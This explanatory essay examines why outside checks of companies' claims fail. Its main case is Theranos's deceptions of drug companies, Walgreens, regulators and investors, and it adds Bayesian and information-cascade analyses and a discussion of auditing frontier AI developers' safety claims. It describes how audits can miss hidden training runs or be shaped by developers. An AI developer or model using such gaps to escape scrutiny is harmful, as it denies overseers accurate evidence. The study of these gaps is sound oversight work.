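# Why external verification of company safety and capability claims fails

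## What does it take to verify a company's technical claim?

External verification means that people outside a company's management check whether its claims are true. An audit is a more structured version in which outsiders use unpublished company information to examine claims or practices against a standard. Passengers, lenders and shoppers rely on such checks because few of them could inspect an aircraft or a set of accounts themselves. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face less rigorous outside scrutiny than food suppliers do. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, conceded in 2020 that outsiders can find it hard to verify whether an organisation's AI systems reflect its stated principles.

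Much of what is known about failed checks comes from fraud cases, because courts and investigators later reconstruct who examined what. Comparing an AI company's audit with these cases does not imply that the company commits fraud, because the comparison is between the checks. A check too weak to catch a lie will usually miss an honest mistake too.

### Kinds of claim

A capability claim is a company's statement about what its technology can do, such as that a kit measures vitamin D from a drop of blood or that a model proves theorems. Verifying one usually means comparing the technology with a method people already trust, on cases the company did not pick. *Concordance of three point of care testing devices* describes an ordinary example. Researchers recruited fifty people at Birmingham Dental Hospital, took a spot of blood from the finger and a control sample from a vein, and analysed the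 49 usable results. This design does not require knowing how the kit works.

A safety claim is a statement that a technology, or the way a company builds and uses it, keeps harm below some level. It is harder to verify than a capability claim because the failures that matter are rare. If a tester runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no harmful outcome, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would produce about 3,000 harmful outcomes daily. The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use, including use by people who want to cause harm.

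Companies also make claims about their own practices. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists examples from AI, such as a developer's claim that it will follow the data protocols it has specified, or that it will consult qualified third parties before it publishes a system. Testing the product can't settle these claims. The evidence is in logs, contracts, minutes and interviews with employees. The last example on the list is a promise to act in line with society's interests, which no record could confirm or refute. The report defines a "verifiable claim" as a falsifiable statement whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and arguments, and says that claims about AI development are often too vague to assess from public information.

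Different kinds of claims are easy to confuse. A company that truthfully reports six months of safety testing has made a claim about its practices, but readers tend to interpret it as a claim about safety.

### Blood tests and other credence goods

Many technical products are credence goods, meaning the buyer cannot judge their quality even after using them. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) attribute the problem to the seller knowing more than the buyer, often even after the sale. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck and colleagues distinguish two uses of the term. In the first, customers do not know what they need but can tell afterwards how well off they are, as with a car repair. In the second, customers know what they want but cannot see whether they got it, as with organic food, dolphin-friendly tuna and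 low-emissions electricity.

A patient can't tell whether a cholesterol result is accurate by looking at it or by feeling fine. Checking it requires another measurement somewhere else, which few patients get. *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) compared results for 22 common tests in 60 volunteers, using two large laboratory companies and the finger-prick service of Theranos, a start-up that later collapsed. Fifteen of the 22 measurements differed significantly between services. Eric Schadt, the study's co-senior author, told Medical Xpress (2016) that this happened despite rigorous certification and proficiency standards for laboratories.

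AI models are partly credence goods, which are products whose quality buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. A user can judge many of the answers she gets, but she cannot tell whether the model would help a stranger plan an attack or whether the developer handled her conversation as promised.

### Five requirements for a check

Buyers of credence goods need someone else to check the company's claims. The check is worth little unless the checker has access to the product itself, the competence to judge it, independence from the company and freedom to report the findings, and unless a failed claim has consequences.

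Verifying a technical claim requires access to the actual product and records, not just a demonstration unit or a summary. For an AI developer, the 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues lists model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff interviews. It grades audits on a scale of AI Assurance Levels, partly by how much of this the auditor sees. Access achieves little without competence, because an inspector who can examine everything may still miss a fault she has not been trained to recognise. The paper calls for auditors of frontier AI to have expertise in model evaluation, safety, security and corporate governance, and suggests that organisations lacking some of this expertise form consortia or subcontract.

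Independence matters because a checker who hopes to be rehired has a reason to look less hard. The paper therefore proposes that auditors disclose financial ties, and that people who move between companies and auditors wait out a cooling-off period. Checkers also need the freedom to report what they find. An independent expert who has signed a confidentiality agreement may find a serious fault and have no way to tell the people who rely on the claim. In frontier AI, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

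When a company's claim fails a check, a regulator can revoke the company's licence, a customer can cancel or an investor can withdraw funding. Without such consequences, companies have little reason to limit themselves to claims they can support.

Even when a good checker verifies a claim, the buyer still has to trust someone. *How Theranos Created and Destroyed Investors' Trust* (Grayson, 2016) discusses the sociologist Susan Shapiro's point that third parties shift the trust problem from one body to another. The buyer has to ask whether the agency or the auditor is trustworthy instead of whether the company is.

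### How far a clean report should move belief

Bayes' rule puts a number on what a clean report is worth. In terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(clean report | claim true) / P(clean report | claim false)

The prior odds are the reader's odds that the claim is true before she sees the report, and the posterior odds are her odds afterwards. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

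Suppose a reader thinks a firm is 50% likely to be sound, and a checker then passes it. If the checker passes 95% of sound firms and 20% of unsound ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, so the odds become 4.75 to 1 and her belief rises to 4.75 / 5.75, or about 83%. If a laxer checker passes 80% of unsound firms and the same share of sound ones, the ratio is about 1.19 and her belief rises only to about 54%. She learns almost nothing from the laxer checker's clean report, even though it may be worded exactly like the stricter one's.

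How much a clean report should raise a reader's belief depends mostly on the share of unsound firms that pass. Even if the strict checker passed every sound firm, the reader's belief after a clean report would be 83.3% instead of 82.6%. It also depends on the reader's starting belief. Someone who gave the claim a 10% chance should move to about 35% after a clean report from the strict checker, and to about 12% after one from the lax checker. A failing report from the lax checker is more informative than a clean one. From even odds, it should cut belief to 20%, because that checker passes nearly every firm.

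Poor access, thin expertise and financial dependence all weaken verification by raising the share of unsound companies that pass. Limits on reporting can have the same effect even when every checker is strict. Suppose an unsound company hires four strict checkers, whose errors are independent, and publishes only a favourable report. Each checker has a 20% chance of passing it, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A sound company that did the same would almost always get a favourable report. A reader who knew how the report came about should therefore give the claim about a 63% chance of being true, compared with 83% after a single strict check.

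The same arithmetic applies to multiple endorsements. If two strict checkers work independently and both pass a firm, a reader's confidence in the firm should rise from 50% to about 96%. The second report adds no evidence if the second checker relied on the first.

### Mathematical proofs, which outsiders can check cheaply

A few technical claims can be checked with almost no chance that a false one passes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 45% of the papers came with code in the proof-checking language Lean, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a mathematicians' blog about Lean.

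Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A person or an AI writes the theorem and every step of its proof as code, and the computer accepts the proof only if each step follows. According to Lean's creator, the part that everyone has to trust is a small kernel, and users can export a proof and check it independently (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). Lean therefore meets most of the requirements for a good check. The code is public, much of the competence needed to check a proof is built into the kernel, and anyone can run it and publish the results without OpenAI's permission.

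Even a proof that a computer can check may take substantial computing resources to verify. The AI developer Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long. Anthropic asked a mathematician to look at it, but his computer ran out of memory, and he told the company that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile. The proof then compiled on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him.

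Manuscripts without Lean code take more work to check. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of them over a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, and it revised 14 more, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with catching the problem, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit caught it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked through thirty manuscripts connected to his specialty and found seven relevant, only one of them verified in Lean. He said that acceptance would take time, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos*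 (2026).

A checked proof establishes only the statement in the code, which may differ from the paper's headline result. Of 290 results with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper's headline result is Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had supplied the code to accompany the papers and had never claimed that it proved every main theorem.

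A checked theorem doesn't establish how capable the model is, because that also depends on which problems it failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish those problems. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the research was conducted properly. In August 2026, mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results. *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports that the company told Scientific American it took responsibility for the correctness of those results.

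### Why no such certificate exists for "this model is safe"

No one can supply a file that proves a model is safe the way a Lean file proves a theorem. The first difficulty is stating the claim formally. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A competent reader can spot the mistake because everyone agrees on what the theorem should say. There is no agreed formal definition of "safe" to check a statement against. Someone has to decide which harms count, caused by whom, in what setting and how often, and another reasonable person will decide differently.

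Verifying a company's claim involves examining much more than the model. In their 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues locate risk in the interaction of software, computing hardware and governance, and point out that a model can do harm even if the company never releases it to customers. They call testing one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole system an "abstraction error". The system also keeps changing as developers adjust models and the software around them and users find new things to do. Unlike a proven theorem, an accurate audit finding can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They argue that findings should lapse when their assumptions stop holding.

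Perhaps the deepest difference between checking a Lean proof and auditing a company is how easily omissions can be found. If a proof has the placeholder "sorry" where a step is missing, the code still compiles, but Lean issues a warning, so anyone who runs it can find the gap. An audit with a missing training run can look exactly like a complete one. The paper's term for this is the "completeness problem". The auditor has to confirm that the company has shown every relevant system, training run and decision process, and she cannot do that by examining only what the company has shown her.

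Most claims about AI can't be formally proven, so verifying a safety claim usually means finding evidence that makes it more or less likely. In a 2020 report, Brundage and colleagues distinguish formal proof from this weaker support and accept that some important claims can't be verified at all. They borrow a method from aviation, nuclear power and defence, in which engineers break a broad claim into smaller ones and state the argument that connects each to its evidence. When the broad claim is that a system is safe, engineers call the result a safety case. A reader can check the logic of a safety case but still has to decide how much to trust the people who gathered the evidence.

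Whether to rely on checkers' approval depends on how often they would pass an unsound company, and outsiders seldom know that rate. Checkers do not publish it, and most could not calculate it, because they record a false claim that nobody has exposed as a success. The best evidence for estimating it comes from companies that passed their checks and later turned out to be unsound.

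## How did Theranos pass so many outside checks?

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and promised a small machine that could run any standard laboratory test on a few drops of blood from a finger. Theranos only ever ran twelve kinds of test on its own device, the Edison. It ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, according to *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), the federal appeal ruling that upheld the fraud convictions of Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani.

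The public learned little of this until October 2015. Before then, drug companies, a pharmacy chain, a university hospital, regulators and investors all had chances to test the device. Some found that something was wrong but had no reason to publish it.

### The drug companies' doubts

Drug companies were the first outsiders well placed to check Theranos's technology. From 2008, several worked with Theranos on studies of it, and their staff knew how to read a validation report. According to the prosecutors' *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023), Pfizer found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device. Schering-Plough found her "cagey", and Celgene dropped Theranos to stay with the established method. Theranos's income from drug companies stopped in 2011.

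These checks worked, but Theranos gave a very different account of them to Walgreens, the pharmacy chain it approached next. In April 2010 Holmes emailed Walgreens three reports with the logos of Pfizer, Schering-Plough and GlaxoSmithKline, and called them independent due diligence reports from those companies. Theranos had written all three, and Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the logos and strengthened the conclusions shortly before sending the reports.

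Holmes was still sending the reports to investors in 2014. Daniel Mosley, who invested that year, described the supposed Pfizer study as the most extensive evidence he had that the technology was reliable. A call to Pfizer would probably have exposed the forgery. In 2010, consultants had urged Walgreens to speak to the companies that had supposedly validated the device.

### The consultant Walgreens hired

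Walgreens also hired Kevin Hunter, who knew how to test the claim. He ran a small clinical laboratory consultancy and had spent eight years at Quest Diagnostics, a large testing company. In August 2010 he travelled with a Walgreens team to Theranos's offices in Palo Alto. The publisher Knopf Doubleday has posted an extract about the visit from *Bad Blood*, the 2018 book by the reporter John Carreyrou.

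Two weeks earlier, Hunter had asked for a live vitamin D test. He wanted Theranos to test his blood and a Walgreens executive's, and Stanford Hospital to test both men again that evening, so he could compare the results. He had a pathologist standing by at the hospital. Holmes said he had given her too little notice. Hunter also asked twice to see the laboratory, and she refused. When he went to the bathroom, Balwani waited outside the door and walked him back.

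Walgreens had signed its contract with Theranos on 30 July, more than three weeks before the visit, according to *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Walgreens' Motion for Summary Judgment* (Sobol, Heller and colleagues, 2023), a brief for customers who sued the chain. The brief gives one side's account but draws on emails and sworn testimony. Hunter then recommended that a reputable laboratory run parallel tests and that Walgreens place a project director inside Theranos, tour the laboratory and open a device to see how it worked. Walgreens did none of this and forbade him to open a device. It then asked him to stay away from meetings with Theranos and moved him from evaluating the technology to implementing the partnership. Executives were worried that CVS, a rival chain, would make a deal with Theranos first.

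Walgreens had a two-page report from Johns Hopkins, the university hospital, instead of a test. Hopkins staff had attended a four-hour meeting and reviewed data that Theranos supplied. They called the technology "novel" and "sound", but added a disclaimer that they were not endorsing any product. Hopkins never validated the device. One of its scientists told Holmes that his researchers would need it in their own laboratory to do so, according to Wall Street Journal reporting reproduced in California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight*.

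Walgreens signed a larger agreement in June 2012, which included a $100 million "innovation fee", without receiving any financial statements from Theranos. Walgreens later told the court that Theranos staff had insisted throughout that the devices worked, Courthouse News reported. The judge ruled in May 2023 that a jury could find Walgreens "willfully blind". Walgreens settled the consumers' claims that month, before a jury could decide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Walgreens settles consumer claims that it knew Theranos was a fraud* (2023).

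### A licence for the laboratory

The 2012 agreement also changed which regulator would review the tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, seemed likely to object to unapproved machines in shops. Under the agreement, shop staff would instead collect blood and send it to a laboratory that Theranos ran under a federal licence called CLIA certification, which covers how a laboratory operates and doesn't show that a new device works. A laboratory can begin testing once it has reported its own equipment and staff, and inspectors visit every two years. Hunter testified that the inspectors make sure "the four corners of the building are in order" and do nothing to validate the tests.

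When Theranos got its first certificate in 2011, Hunter warned Walgreens that the company must have told regulators only about conventional equipment. He seems to have been right. CLIA laboratories have to pass regular proficiency tests, and in June 2012 Theranos gave two Walgreens executives reports showing that it had used conventional machines for these tests. That October Walgreens hired another consultant, Paul Rust, for one day. Sobol and colleagues recount that one of the two executives told Rust just to review the data Theranos provided. The summaries he saw did not identify the machines, and he objected that a meaningful review would include visiting the laboratory and talking to its scientists.

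In 2013, Theranos led regulators along a route that included only other manufacturers' machines, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. Walgreens managers still cited Theranos's CLIA certification when nurses in its shops doubted the finger-prick results.

### Demonstrations

Theranos launched its service in Walgreens shops in September 2013 without having validated a single test for patients on any version of its device. Several of its scientists had resigned before the launch. Walgreens executives had visited that summer for a demonstration. The SEC (2018), the US securities regulator, alleged that Holmes had staff fill the demonstration room with Edison devices and miniLabs, the Edison's unfinished successor. Staff pricked the executives' fingers, then ran part of the testing on commercial machines that Theranos engineers had modified. Holmes also walked the visitors past rows of miniLabs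 in the clinical laboratory, although Theranos never used one for a patient. She and the company settled the case without admitting or denying the allegations (Korosec, 2018, *Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes Charged With Massive Fraud By SEC*).

Investors and other important guests got similar treatment. According to Nguyen, they sat with a device they believed was analysing their blood. It was running a "null protocol", in effect a dummy run, while staff secretly tested some of the samples on other machines. The guests would have had much the same experience whether or not the device worked, so the demonstration had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

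### What investors asked for and what they got

Theranos raised more than $700 million between late 2013 and 2015. Prospective investors typically met Holmes, watched a demonstration and received a binder. The SEC's list of the binder's usual contents includes company documents, a letter from Holmes, slides, the reports with drug-company logos, financial projections and press articles, but no audited accounts. The projections showed revenue of more than $100 million for 2014, but actual revenue was little more than $100,000. Theranos had given the actual figure to a firm it hired to value its common stock, so at least one outsider had numbers that contradicted the binder.

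PFM, a healthcare fund, asked better questions than most. In January 2014 it sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of questions meant to remove any ambiguity about what the device could do. They replied that the device had no limitations. When PFM's managing partner tried the service at a Walgreens shop, staff drew blood from a vein instead of his finger. Holmes and Balwani falsely assured him that Theranos had still used its own device. The SEC alleged that when other prospective investors tried the service, Holmes had employees remove tests from their orders if Theranos could not run them on finger-prick blood.

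Holmes had told PFM that work for the military and drug companies had brought in more than $200 million. The real totals were about $290,000 from the military and $9.6 million from drug companies.

Chris Lucas of Black Diamond Ventures, who invested in 2006 and again in 2013, checked much less. *Theranos*, a law firm's memorandum on the trial by Cohen, Koukios and Wong, reports his testimony that he had little visibility into the company and relied on his strong relationship with Holmes. The jury could not agree on the count about his investment, but it convicted Holmes on the counts about PFM and two other investors from 2014. Cohen and colleagues think the defence had some success in pointing out how little investors had checked.

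Walgreens had gathered good evidence about the device without setting out to test it, by tracking how often shop staff had to draw blood from a vein. Theranos kept promising to bring the share of vein draws below 10% but never got it below 40%. By August 2014, Walgreens had cut its 2015 target from 500 shops to 200. Holmes kept giving investors projections that assumed 900 shops, and the investors never saw Walgreens' count of vein draws.

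### The board and the magazine profiles

Theranos's board at various times included the former secretaries of state Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, the former defence secretary William Perry, the former senators Sam Nunn and Bill Frist (who had been a surgeon), and General James Mattis. Norman Paradis, who had worked on developing medical tests, pointed out in Scientific American's *The Rise and Fall of Theranos* that none of them had expertise in laboratory testing or diagnostics. In early 2014 the board and shareholders approved a new class of shares for Holmes alone, with 100 votes each. Shareholders had only a few days to consider the change. It gave her more than 99% of the votes, so she could replace any director who pressed her too hard.

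At least one director knew enough to catch a lie. Holmes told investors in 2013 and 2014 that the US military was using the device in battle and on medical evacuation helicopters. Mattis had overseen American operations in the Middle East until March 2013 and then joined the board. He later testified that the military never put the device into the field. An investor who had asked him would probably have learned that the claim was false.

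Press coverage gave investors what looked like independent confirmation. In September 2013, a Wall Street Journal piece, which prosecutors said Holmes had reviewed and approved, credited Theranos with automating more than 1,000 laboratory tests. Fortune put her on its cover in June 2014 and reported that Theranos did not buy analysers from third parties. Holmes had told the reporter this, and she then sent the article to investors. Investors who trusted the company's slides more after reading Fortune were relying on Holmes's word both times. Prosecutors later used her false statements to the press as evidence at trial.

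### What ended it

The employees who ran the tests knew about the problems first. Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory in October 2013, once ran a quality check on an Edison before testing a patient for vitamin D. In this check, the machine measures a sample whose true value is known, and a result more than two standard deviations from that value counts as a failure. The Edison failed twice. A colleague from research then deleted two data points as outliers, tested the patient's blood and sent out the result. According to *Startup Ethics*, a paper on the case, Cheung testified that this happened often and that Theranos had no definition of an outlier.

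Tyler Shultz, another employee and the grandson of board member George Shultz, took similar concerns directly to Holmes. Adam Rosendorff, the laboratory's director, resigned in November 2014 because he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. Theranos replaced him with Balwani's dermatologist, who visited the laboratory twice and worked about ten hours that year.

Carreyrou, then at the Wall Street Journal, was investigating Theranos by the spring of 2015. By May, Holmes and Balwani had identified Cheung, Shultz and Rosendorff as his likely sources, and Holmes threatened them with lawsuits. She also tried to stop the story, but the newspaper published it on 15 October. It reported that Theranos did the vast majority of its tests on machines from companies such as Siemens, and quoted a former senior employee who said that in December 2014 Theranos routinely used the Edison for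 only 15 kinds of test. Theranos disputed this. According to the court record, the Edison never ran more than 12 kinds.

An employee had complained to regulators about quality checks, and inspectors from the FDA and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that oversees laboratories, had already arrived unannounced in August and September. They saw far more than inspectors had in 2013. In a 121-page report, CMS found that Theranos had reported patients' results after failed quality checks, and that the deficiencies put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos replied that the findings did not apply to the whole of the California laboratory, and that it processed more than 90% of its tests in Arizona, according to Reuters (2016).

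Theranos's new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, reviewed the data and judged the Edison unsuitable for clinical use. The device had, for example, detected in women's blood a prostate marker that only men should have. In March 2016 Theranos voided all the patient results the Edison had produced in 2014 and 2015, about 50,000 to 60,000. Patients had received false results, including an HIV diagnosis and a warning of miscarriage in a healthy pregnancy. Holmes's jury nevertheless acquitted her of defrauding patients, while Balwani's, in a separate trial, convicted him on those counts as well as others.

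### An outside test of the results

The comparison by Kidd and colleagues is probably the best public evidence on what Theranos's customers were buying. Over five days in late July 2015, the team sent 60 healthy volunteers in Phoenix to two Theranos shop counters each, and took blood from their veins before and after. Each volunteer's four draws took place within six and a half hours. The team divided the vein samples between two competitors, Quest and LabCorp. Each volunteer could have two results from Theranos and six from each competitor for each of the 22 tests, for a total of up to 2,640 measurements from Theranos and 7,920 from each competitor.

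| | Theranos | LabCorp | Quest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results outside the normal range | 12.2% | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Missing results | 2.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

The percentages come from Cardiovascular Business. The odds of an out-of-range result were about 1.6 times as high at Theranos. The volunteers were healthy, and such results can send people for needless tests. Theranos's cholesterol readings were also 9% lower on average, according to The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos*. In that article, a co-author of the study said that most of the variation was within clinically accepted limits, but that in several cases it would have led to wrong medical decisions.

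Theranos complained of "major problems" with the study. Some caution is reasonable, because the team judged each result against the normal range of the service that produced it, and differences in those ranges could account for part of the gap. The finding that 15 of the 22 measurements differed between services also includes differences between Quest and LabCorp.

The study probably didn't test the Edison. Prosecutors wrote that Theranos had stopped using it by July 2015, so the volunteers' blood most likely went through other companies' machines. Scientific American's essay noted in 2016 that outsiders could not tell which machines Theranos had used. The study measured the accuracy of the service, which is what a patient would care about. It appeared in March 2016, five months after the newspaper article, so it confirmed a problem that had already been reported. But it needed only volunteers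 and a pharmacy counter, not permission from Theranos, and Walgreens could have run a similar study as soon as the shops opened.

### Which lies would have beaten a careful checker?

Some of the deception was good enough to fool a competent person. PFM asked the right question in writing and got a false answer. The staged demonstrations would have fooled an engineer who had to stay in the visitors' room. By 2014 even Hunter's comparison with Stanford Hospital might have failed to show whether the Edison could measure vitamin D, because Theranos could have run his sample on a commercial machine and got an accurate result.

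The Hopkins scientist's condition avoids that problem. The company cannot switch machines if an outside laboratory tests the device in its own facility with blood samples whose values the company doesn't know. Theranos had no device that could have passed such a check across the range of blood tests it advertised.

Other claims could be checked without knowledge of blood testing. Pfizer could say whether it had written a report, Walgreens whether it planned 900 shops, and an accountant whether $100 million had come in. Theranos could have refused to cooperate, as it did with Hunter, but a refusal is also evidence. It isn't conclusive, because a company with a real invention may keep visitors out of its laboratory to protect trade secrets. Hunter's vitamin D test, however, would have revealed nothing about how the machine worked. A company with a working device had little to lose by agreeing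 to the test, so Walgreens should have taken that refusal more seriously than the refusal to let visitors into the laboratory.

### Doubts before the collapse

People tend to overrate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. This hindsight bias is common in writing about Theranos. An expert witness for the customers who sued Walgreens said the company's early claims were obviously unrealistic to anyone who knew laboratory testing, but he said this years after the collapse. Paradis gave good scientific reasons for doubt, such as the tissue fluid that mixes with finger-prick blood and can change the concentration of large molecules, but published them in 2016, when regulators were already proposing to ban Holmes from the industry.

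Doubts that people acted on beforehand are stronger evidence. Xconomy's *Inside the House of Lies at Theranos* describes two early ones. Phyllis Gardner, a professor of medicine at Stanford, told the 19-year-old Holmes that her first idea, a skin patch that would diagnose an infection and deliver the drug for it, would never work. Holmes soon dropped the idea, so Gardner's warning is weak evidence about the later machine. The investment firm MedVenture Associates, which knew medical technology, asked Holmes technical questions she could not answer, and she left after about an hour. That meeting is better evidence, though investors reject many founders and people forget the ones rightly rejected for ordinary reasons.

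Pfizer's staff had stronger grounds, because they had read a Theranos report and found it unbelievable. Hunter's position in 2010 is perhaps the most useful for judging what others should have done. Theranos claimed it could develop hundreds of tests within weeks, which he thought impossible, and nobody had shown him a single result he could compare with another laboratory's, but he did not know that the device failed. At least one Walgreens executive told Hunter he shared his concerns about whether the technology was ready, but said that Walgreens had to assume it would become real and that Theranos could get there with the chain's help.

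## Why do experienced investors not test the technology?

Walgreens skipped the tests its consultant proposed partly because it feared losing Theranos to CVS. Venture capitalists, who invest other people's money in young private companies, often have the same fear of losing a deal to a competitor. They can also tolerate bad investments, because a fund makes most of its profit on a few companies that do extremely well and can lose no more than it put into each of the others.

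### What a test is worth to a fund

Suppose a fund can put $10 million into a start-up and thinks there is a 10% chance that the technology doesn't work. The fund would lose the $10 million if the technology doesn't work and get back $30 million on average if it does. Investing without a test has an expected profit of 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10 = $17 million. A free and perfect test would raise that to $18 million, because the fund wouldn't invest if the technology failed the test.

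But a test takes time, and a rival may close the deal first. Once the chance of losing the deal passes 1 in 18, or about 6%, the fund does better by not testing. If the fund instead thought there was a 50% chance the technology didn't work, it should accept up to a 50% risk of losing the deal. So whether to test depends heavily on how suspicious the fund already is, and a list of respected earlier investors tends to make it less suspicious.

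The calculation leaves out everyone except the fund. The Theranos patients who received false results don't appear in it.

A test becomes even less likely when several funds share the deal. If five funds split the $10 million equally, a perfect test still saves $1 million in expected losses, but each fund saves only $200,000. A $400,000 test would be worth buying for the group, but no fund would buy it alone. Each fund can also hope that another has already tested the technology.

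### How venture capitalists check

*How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 885 venture capitalists at 681 firms, starting in November 2015, a few weeks after the Wall Street Journal's first article on Theranos. Firms reported that they spent an average of 118 hours on due diligence, the investigation before an investment, and called ten references.

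| Average per firm | All | IT specialists | Healthcare specialists | Early-stage | Late-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of due diligence | 118 | 76 | 120 | 81 | 184 |
| References called | 10 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 13 |
| Days to close a deal | 83 | 59 | 98 | 73 | 106 |
| Ranked the team as most important | 47% | 50% | 32% | 53% | 39% |
| Ranked the product as most important | 13% | 12% | 34% | 12% | 8% |

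Respondents reported working 55 hours a week, so 118 hours is about two weeks of one person's work. That time has to cover references, the market and competitors as well as the technology. The survey had no question on how much of it went to testing the product, so 118 hours is only an upper limit on testing time.

The survey also shows that firms compete for deals. They made 1.7 formal offers for every deal they closed, partly because other firms were bidding for the same companies. Some occasionally made an offer before starting formal due diligence, to secure the deal.

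Forty-four per cent of firms said they often made investment decisions by gut feeling. Only 11% analysed their past investments quantitatively, so most would struggle to say how often they had backed a company whose technology didn't work.

The survey's figures are self-reported and predate the AI boom. The median respondent placed their previous fund in the top quarter, so either the sample leaned towards successful firms or some respondents overstated their performance. If the sample did lean that way, and successful firms check more carefully than others, the averages overstate how much checking happens.

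Investors can reasonably judge the founders instead of the product, because a very young company may have nothing to test and a good team can replace a bad product. Investors who specialize in healthcare, where products are often testable, were nearly three times as likely as IT specialists to rank the product first. However, references and meetings are a poor way to identify a founder who is persuasive but wrong.

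### Why a crowd of backers adds little evidence

A fund that does not test the technology itself may take comfort from the funds that invested before it. Its confidence in their judgment should depend on whether they decided independently. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how people who each reason correctly can end up copying one another's mistake.

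In a simple version of their model, a company's technology either works or doesn't, with equal probability. Investors decide in turn whether to invest. Each has one piece of private evidence, which is right with probability *p*, and sees earlier investors' decisions but not their evidence. An investor whose information is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

Take a company whose technology doesn't work.

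- The first investor relies on her own evidence. It misleads her with probability 1 − p, and she invests.
- The second invests if his evidence is also misleading. If it is correct, it cancels out what he infers from the first investor's decision, so he tosses a coin. The probability that both invest is (1 − p)(1 − p/2), or (1 − p)(2 − p)/2.
- The third sees two investments. If her own evidence is unfavourable, it cancels the first investor's, but the second investor's decision still counts slightly in the company's favour. She invests whatever her evidence is.

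The fourth investor therefore learns nothing new from her decision and is in the same position as she was. He and everyone after him invest too, a pattern called an information cascade.

If both of the first two investors decline, a cascade of refusals starts in the same way. If they disagree, which happens with probability p(1 − p), their decisions cancel and the third investor starts afresh. Dividing the chance of a wrong cascade in one round by the chance that the round starts any cascade gives the long-run probability that everyone ends up wrong:

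P(wrong cascade) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / 2(1 − p + p²)

When each investor's evidence is right 70% of the time, the chance that investors deciding in turn settle on the wrong answer is 0.39 / 1.58, or about 25%, compared with 30% for one investor deciding alone. So a reader who starts at even odds should be 70% confident after seeing one investor independently choose to invest, and about 75% confident after seeing fifty invest in turn. If eleven investors had written down their verdicts before seeing anyone else's, the majority would have been wrong about 8% of the time.

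Cascades also start quickly. At the same accuracy, one has begun by the end of the fourth decision about 96% of the time. Once a cascade has begun, an investor has no reason to pay for another piece of evidence of the usual quality, because it could not change her decision.

A much more accurate test could still reverse a favourable cascade. Suppose an investor commissions a test that compares the technology with an established method and is right 95% of the time, and the technology fails. The odds that the technology works then move from about 3 to 1 in favour to about 6 to 1 against. Each fund therefore has the least reason to buy the test that would help all of them most.

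### How well the model fits real investors

Real investors differ from those in the model in ways that can make the evidence better or worse. They talk to each other, and if they share test results as well as enthusiasm, later investors have more evidence. Some also know much more than others, and an expert can ignore the crowd. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024) points out that watching others can pool information efficiently as well as block it.

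In the simple model every investor pays the same price, but a start-up's shares usually cost more after a successful funding round. The higher price gives an investor with unfavourable evidence more reason to stay out. Romano's *Informational cascades in financial economics* reviews theoretical work in which cascades can arise in financial markets even though prices carry information.

Other differences make a list of backers even weaker evidence than the model implies. Investors who meet the same founder and watch the same demonstration are likely to make the same mistake, whereas the model treats their errors as independent. The model also assumes that everyone can see refusals, but start-ups announce who invested and rarely mention who declined. Later Theranos investors could see its famous backers but probably knew nothing of MedVenture's meeting with Holmes.

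A cascade is easy to overturn because it rests on very few decisions. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain why a little new public information can suddenly reverse a large group's behavior. One newspaper article can end years of investors' confidence in a company if that confidence was never based on much evidence.

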